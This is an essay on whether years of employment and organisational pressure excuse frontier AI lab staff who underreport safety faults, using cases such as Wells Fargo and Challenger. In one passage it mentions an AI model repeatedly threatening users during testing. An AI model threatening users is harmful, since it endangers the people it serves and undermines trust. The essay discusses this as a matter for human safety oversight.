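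She can best protect herself against both mistakes and blame by writing down what could go wrong, how many people it could affect, and how sure she is, before she learns what her manager wants. If her estimate later proves wrong, her colleagues can see whether it was reasonable. If she leaves it out because she suspects the figure would stop the release, she has done much the same as the manager who asked the testers to hold back their report until after the launch.

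## What years of employment do to judgment

A safety tester in her first month at a frontier lab may write down every danger she can think of. Five years later she may leave some of them out because they no longer seem worth mentioning, though nobody told her to. Milgram's participants spent only about an hour in the laboratory, too little time for this to happen to them. If years at a company change what an employee notices, she may have an excuse that no participant had, and it may get stronger the longer she stays.

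### Who joins and who stays

A company's staff can grow more alike in outlook without anyone changing their mind, because interviewers tend to prefer keen candidates and doubters tend to leave. Suppose a lab hires 100 people, of whom 40 are worried about the work and 60 aren't, and that each year 30 percent of the worried and 10 percent of the others leave. After four years, about 10 worried and 39 unworried employees remain, so the worried share has fallen from 40 to about 20 percent through departures alone.

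In *Moral Mazes* (1988), the sociologist Robert Jackall studied what companies reward in the people who stay. He quotes a former vice-president who said that what is right in the corporation is "what the guy above you wants from you". The book rests on fieldwork in the 1980s among upper-middle managers. Jackall worked mainly in a chemical company, a textile company and a public relations firm, but he also gathered material from 36 other corporations that refused him full access, and studied 18 whistleblowers (Jackall, 2009, *Moral Mazes Redux*).

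He found that ambitious managers worked out what their bosses valued and shaped their manners, vocabulary and eventually habits of thought to match. In an interview with Laroche (2006), he said that some people drop out or settle for a job that doesn't demand this, while others "make themselves into the men and women that their organizations desire".

Jackall's study is good evidence of how managers talked and what got them promoted, but weaker evidence that the companies changed them. He studied people who had already risen to upper-middle management, so he couldn't easily tell whether the company had changed them or they had suited it all along.

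An employee who arrived unworried and stayed unworried can't claim that the job damaged her judgment. At most, she has an indirect excuse, because selection removed the colleagues who might have pointed out what she was missing.

### How a newcomer learns what is normal

The management scholars Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand tried to explain how people who are honest at home can take part in corruption at work without feeling much conflict. Ashforth and Anand (2003), in *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations*, offer a theoretical model rather than new data. One part of it is socialisation, the way newcomers learn a group's values and habits. According to University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual*, it works roughly like this:

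1. A newcomer gets to know experienced colleagues, who behave as though the corrupt practice were normal.
2. They all tell him the same story about it, and encourage him to put his misgivings down to naivety.
3. When he joins in, they reward him and call him "loyal" or "aggressive".
4. If he still resists, they make pointed remarks, and if that fails they shut him out until he quits.

In the last step, the people the group can't persuade leave, so socialisation turns back into selection. The earlier steps are gentle, which may make them more effective than threats. Friendly colleagues can talk someone out of doubts he might have acted on, whereas someone who obeys out of fear can still think the practice is wrong.

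Jenkins and Delbridge (2017), in *Trusted to Deceive*, applied the model to a lawful British company they call VoiceTel. Its receptionists answered the telephone for other businesses and hid from callers that they worked elsewhere. The researchers interviewed 66 people there, including 48 receptionists, 30 of whom discussed lying as part of the job. They found that receptionists had felt uncomfortable about lying at first but overcame this with time and came to take pride in doing it well. The receptionists justified the lies mainly by saying that they gave customers a better service and did no harm.

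The study gives the model some support, but the receptionists described their early feelings from memory, and the researchers hadn't originally planned to ask about lying. The study also doesn't show that the receptionists' judgment got worse, because they may have been right that such small lies hurt nobody. A medical student who no longer feels faint at the sight of blood has become a better doctor, and her earlier discomfort was no guide to what she should do.

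An engineer at a frontier lab may likewise be alarmed the first time she sees a model threaten a user and unmoved the fiftieth time. She may have learned that this particular fault is harmless and why, or only that her colleagues don't react to it. If she can explain what she has learned about the fault since her first week, her calm probably comes from experience.

### Tasks that stop raising questions

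Anand's example of routine is an American pharmacy company. It had found that Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people, rejected 10 percent of its claims by mistake. One official decided to make up the loss by submitting every tenth claim twice. He told himself that the company was only taking what it was due. After he left, a data entry operator went on duplicating every tenth claim without knowing why, because that was how the job was done.

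The official had faced a moral question and answered it badly. The operator received his decision only as an instruction, after he had left the company and no one there knew the reason for it. Because she never faced a moral question, her excuse is much better than his, at least until she wonders why anyone would want the same claim twice.

The same could happen at a lab that has done nothing corrupt. Suppose a team sensibly decides to skip a slow safety test for minor updates. Two years later the updates are much larger, but the form still defaults to "minor" and nobody changes it. A new engineer who has never heard of the test has a good excuse, but a colleague who helped design it does not, because she knows what it was for and could see that the updates had grown.

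Jackall adds that large organisations separate people from the results of their decisions. Senior managers rarely meet the workers they dismiss or the customers their products injure. Few companies have a formal system for assigning blame, so a manager who is promoted quickly can "outrun" his mistakes and leave them to his successor.

This undermines the idea that years on the job must improve a person's judgment. People don't get much better at a task, even after years of practice, if they can't see the results of their attempts. Frontier labs may do better here than Jackall's companies, since software engineers normally record who changed each piece of code. But they don't necessarily record who argued for a release and what that person expected to happen.

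### When doubt becomes expensive

Over the years, an employee usually gains more reasons to want her work to be right. It pays for her house, most of her friends do it too, and she may have told her parents that she is making AI safe. Then a former colleague publishes a warning. If he is right, she has spent six years on something harmful, so she reads his article looking for mistakes and the company's reply looking for reassurance. She is sincere, but she demands stronger evidence for the warning than for the reply.

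She may also change her views to fit what she has already done. In a 1959 experiment, the psychologist Leon Festinger and a colleague had students spend an hour on dull tasks and then tell somebody else that the tasks were enjoyable. Students paid $1 for this later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than students paid $20 did. Festinger argued that $20 was reason enough to lie, whereas students who had lied for $1 felt better if they believed what they had said.

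A related experiment published by 39 laboratories in 2024 cast doubt on Festinger's theory. Nearly 5,000 people took part, and many wrote essays that contradicted their own views. The writers' opinions moved towards what they had written, but those who had more choice about writing the essay moved no further than the others, although the theory predicts that they should.

If Festinger was right, high pay could even protect an employee's judgment, because she can admit to herself that she is there for the money. A colleague who took a pay cut to join the mission has more need to believe in it. This is probably too simple, since a large salary also gives a person something to lose by changing her mind. But it's a mistake to assume that the best-paid employees deceive themselves most.

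Wanting something to be true is a poor excuse for believing it. A landlord may sincerely conclude that an old boiler is safe because he doesn't want to spend £3,000 on a new one. His tenants can still blame him if he would have called an engineer had the boiler been in his own house. Similarly, an employee can ask herself whether she would have accepted the safety report that clears her team's model if it had come from a rival.

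### Fake accounts at Wells Fargo

Managers can also keep up pressure for years without ordering anyone to do wrong. According to the SEC, which regulates American financial markets, the bank Wells Fargo set its branch staff onerous sales goals, and pressure from managers to meet them led thousands of employees to break the law or behave unethically. Some committed identity theft or falsified bank records. Others sold customers accounts they believed the customers didn't need and wouldn't use. People inside the bank called many of these practices "gaming".

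Sales manipulation at Wells Fargo went on from 2002 to 2016. An internal investigation had already found an increase in 2004, according to the House Committee on Financial Services' *Republican Staff Report*. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years, Fox Business reports in *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*. It later agreed to a $3 billion settlement over what the Department of Justice called a "years-long practice" of pressing staff to meet unrealistic goals.

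Wells Fargo's independent directors also investigated, and their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) draws on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents. The report concluded that "effect was confused with cause" when managers blamed employees for breaking the rules without asking what drove them to it, as quoted in 6abc's *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings, seizing $75M in compensation*.

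*Manufacturing Obedience*, a blog post, treats the scandal as a corporate version of Milgram's experiment. It argues that bad character can't explain why thousands of people took part, and points instead to quotas that staff couldn't meet honestly, daily supervision and steps small enough to seem manageable. This is a plausible explanation, but as an excuse it has the same problem as Milgram's obedience rate, because 5,300 people can all do something that each of them knows is wrong.

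A target also differs from an order. Milgram's experimenter told the participant which switch to press and offered to take responsibility. A branch manager who demands eight sales by Friday leaves the employee to think of the fake account herself, and can later deny that he asked for it. She can't say she was told to forge a signature, but she can say she saw no honest way to keep her job. That may be a fair claim to mitigation, but it rests on what she stood to lose by refusing and doesn't suggest that years of employment had made her less able to recognize fraud.

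A launch date can work like a sales target. Suppose a lab announces that it will release a model on 1 March and tells its testers to finish by then. Nobody has ordered them to miss anything, but if they find a serious fault on 27 February, they also have to decide whether to be the people who wrecked the launch. A tester who reports the fault as minor has made that choice herself and deserves blame for it. Her managers deserve blame too if they have set such dates for years and never moved one, but that doesn't reduce hers.

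### Civilians, cadets and soldiers under orders

In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) looked for a more basic effect of life in a hierarchy, a change in the sense of agency, which is the feeling of being in control of one's own actions. People tend to judge the delay between an action and its result to be shorter when they chose the action, so researchers use these judgments as an indirect measure of the sense of agency.

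The participants, who were tested in Belgium, worked in pairs and took turns as "agent" and "victim".

The agent could give the victim a real, painful shock for a little extra money. In some rounds he chose whether to give the shock, and in others an experimenter told him what to do. A tone followed each key press, and he estimated the delay between the two.

| Group | People in the analysis | Time in the military | Did estimated delays differ between free choice and orders? |
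|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian students | 39 | None | Yes, they were longer under orders |
| Junior cadets, first study | 38 | Had just started | No reliable difference |
| Junior cadets, second study | 28 | Little | No reliable difference |
| Senior cadets | 30 | About five years of officer training | Yes, they were longer under orders |
| Privates | 27 | About as long as the senior cadets | No reliable difference |

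Caspar and colleagues suggest that taking orders every day lowers people's sense of agency, even when they are free to choose, and that officer training restores it by teaching cadets to answer for their actions. If so, the effect of years in an organisation depends on what it trains people to do, which would be encouraging for a lab that wanted its staff to feel responsible.

But the study is cross-sectional. It compared different people at one time instead of following the same people for years, so the differences it found may reflect who enlisted rather than how service changed them. The senior cadets had master's degrees, while privates needed only an elementary school certificate, and the groups may have differed in other ways before they enlisted. The cadets in the first study had barely begun their training, so it had little time to change them.

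Caspar and colleagues checked one rival explanation, that senior cadets are simply the juniors with a strong sense of agency who stayed on. But juniors who stayed had shown a weaker sense of agency than those who left. This counts against that explanation, but it also suggests that selection affects who remains in the army. To show that training causes the difference, researchers would have to test the same people before and after it, ideally alongside similar people who didn't enlist.

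Another problem is that the researchers measured each estimate against the participant's own average. Someone who felt little agency throughout would therefore score close to zero in both conditions, as would someone who felt a lot. The cadets' scores show that orders made little difference to their sense of agency, but not whether it was consistently low or high.

Uniforms are an unlikely explanation, even though only the soldiers wore them, because *Does the cowl make the monk?* later found that wearing a military uniform raised the sense of agency in free choices. It is less clear how these findings relate to refusing orders. Hardly anyone disobeyed in the 2020 study, and in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a later comparison of civilians and officer cadets, participants showed less sense of agency when they disobeyed than when they obeyed. Estimating a short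 delay is also very different from judging a safety report.

### Four years of damaged seals and one evening

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where two rubber O-rings should have sealed it in. Engineers had known for more than four years that the gas could damage these rings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's records and interviewed people involved to find out why they had kept flying. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she described a gradual process:

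1. In 1981 engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, which the design didn't allow for.
2. They investigated, and tests suggested that a ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint.
3. They classed the damage as an acceptable risk, and the shuttle kept coming back safely.
4. When later flights brought worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted and not with the original design.

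Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, managers and engineers mostly followed the rules and believed their own analysis, contrary to the popular view that managers had broken the rules and knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Both groups had time, expertise and regular formal reviews, which Milgram's participants lacked, and each review made the next decision to fly look better supported.

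Some of them did notice the danger. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned his managers in writing that a failure could cost lives.

The evening before the launch was much more like an hour in Milgram's laboratory. The forecast was unusually cold, and Thiokol's engineers feared the rings would be too stiff to seal. In a hurried teleconference, they advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the joints on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the evidence because gas had also leaked past a ring in warm weather, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

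Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they saw it was no use. A senior manager then told the head of engineering, "Take off your engineer hat and put on your management hat," according to the presidential commission's report, cited by Werhane, Hartman and colleagues in *Obstacles to Ethical Decision-Making*. The head of engineering changed his recommendation, and the company approved the launch.

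A career that lasts decades can still include an hour when someone has little time to decide and an impatient authority demands that they carry on. Thiokol's head of engineering can partly plead haste for what he did in that half hour, but his excuse is weaker than a Milgram participant's because his own engineers had just told him not to launch. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so someone in the same company under similar pressure could still say no.

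That evening was also harder than it had to be because nobody had settled in the years before how cold was too cold. The engineers had to make their case at night with incomplete data. A frontier lab can avoid this by deciding months ahead which test results would stop a release. An employee who had plenty of time to ask for such a rule, and saw why it might matter, can't fully excuse a bad decision on the last night by saying there was no time to think.

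### The letter at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had to make a different kind of hurried decision in November 2023. On Friday the 17th, the board fired Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it but giving no details. On Monday, most employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 had signed, and Altman soon returned.

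Signing may well have been right. The board had put the company at risk without explaining itself, and Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had helped to dismiss Altman, signed the letter and said he regretted his part. Employees also had other motives, since their colleagues were signing, many employees admired Altman, and the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares. Because good reasons, loyalty and money all favoured signing, we can't infer from the number of signatures which mattered most.

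The letter does show that lab employees can defy an authority together and threaten to resign, which Alexander Turner doubted his colleagues at Google DeepMind could do. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, because another company had offered to hire everyone and the staff were supporting their chief executive against a board that few of them dealt with. It would be harder to organise a similar letter against a popular chief executive who wanted to release an unsafe model.

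Anyone who signed the letter can learn something about her own judgment by asking what would have stopped her. One employee may have tried to find out what evidence the board had and signed when it offered none. Another may have signed because 500 names were already on the list. Both may have been right to sign, but only the first employee's method would also work if those 500 people were wrong.

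### Whether slow influences excuse

The best argument for excusing the employee is that these influences can damage her judgment without her noticing. A driver whose eyesight fails gradually may think he sees the road clearly, so he has no reason to slow down. The employee is in a similar position if her colleagues have taught her that her doubts were naive and her daily tasks no longer raise any. To detect the problem, she would have to rely on the same judgment that has been damaged. She may also feel calm, whereas Milgram's participants sweated and trembled, which was at least a sign to them that something was wrong.

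This would be an excuse of impaired reasons-responsiveness, and longer employment would strengthen it. It would also explain how people like Vaughan's engineers, who cared about safety and worked hard at it, still came to accept a danger that an outsider might have found alarming.

Critics can reply that the driver had plenty of warnings, such as eye tests, near misses and passengers who shouted. Lab employees also get warnings, from the news, friends who work elsewhere and colleagues who resign. Some insiders do notice a change. Werhane and colleagues discuss Greg Smith, a director at Goldman Sachs who resigned publicly in 2012, complaining that five managing directors had called their clients "muppets" in the previous year. They acknowledge that nobody can know his motives, but he was able to step back and judge a culture he had once admired. His example doesn't prove that all his colleagues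 could do the same, just as one participant's refusal doesn't prove that everyone in Milgram's laboratory could refuse.

Jackall also gives the critics some support, calling the way managers adapt to their companies "an entirely voluntary process", since managers submit to it to get promoted. But he says in the same interview that even intelligent, well-meaning people "lose track of things" when their employers judge them only on quick results. Someone can choose a career without choosing to lose their judgment, just as a boxer can choose to box without choosing brain damage, though we expect the boxer to know the risk.

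How far an engineer can be excused depends partly on how general the damage to her judgment is. If she sees at once that a rival lab has skipped an important safety test, she can still recognise a skipped test. If she then misses the same fault in her own team's work, the cause is probably partiality rather than impaired judgment, and partiality excuses her less. She has a better claim to be excused if she misses the fault in both places, or if she used to catch such faults and can't say when she stopped.

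It is hard to trace an employee's blame to her decision to join or stay if she couldn't have foreseen the change in her judgment and didn't notice it happening. The critic has to show that there was a time when she could still judge clearly and had some reason to protect herself against the change.

Such a time probably exists for many employees, since it is well known that people adapt to their workplaces. The precautions are also easy to take. In her first month, an engineer could write down what would make her leave and give a copy to a friend outside the company. If one of those things happens and she stays, the friend can ask what she has learned since. She may have a good answer, because first-month opinions can be wrong. If she has none, she has been warned that her judgment may have worsened, as the driver needed to be warned about his failing eyesight.

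Even when tracing succeeds, it usually justifies less blame than deliberate wrongdoing would. A driver who sets off on a long trip without enough sleep is to blame if he causes a crash, but less than if he had swerved at someone on purpose. Similarly, an employee who took no precautions against drifting is to blame for carelessness about her own judgment, but less than a colleague who sees the danger clearly and approves the model anyway.

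There is little evidence of how much any of this happens inside AI labs. Nobody seems to have published fieldwork at a frontier lab comparable to Jackall's, or to have tested the same employees' judgment over several years. The journalist Karen Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees for *Empire of AI* (2025), but interviews can't easily separate people who changed from those who would have stayed anyway. The slow influences failed to hold the employees who resign in protest, and the rest may be unable to tell whether their views have shifted for good reasons.

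An employee who says that the years changed her judgment is making a plausible claim, but she would have to support it from her own history. Old emails might show her objecting in 2024 to a kind of test result that she approved in 2026 without any new evidence. A lab could also test for such changes by giving staff the same anonymised safety reports every year, including some about models whose faults later came to light. If engineers who once caught those faults began to miss them, the lab would have good reason to think that their judgment had got worse, and the engineers could no longer say that they had no way of knowing.
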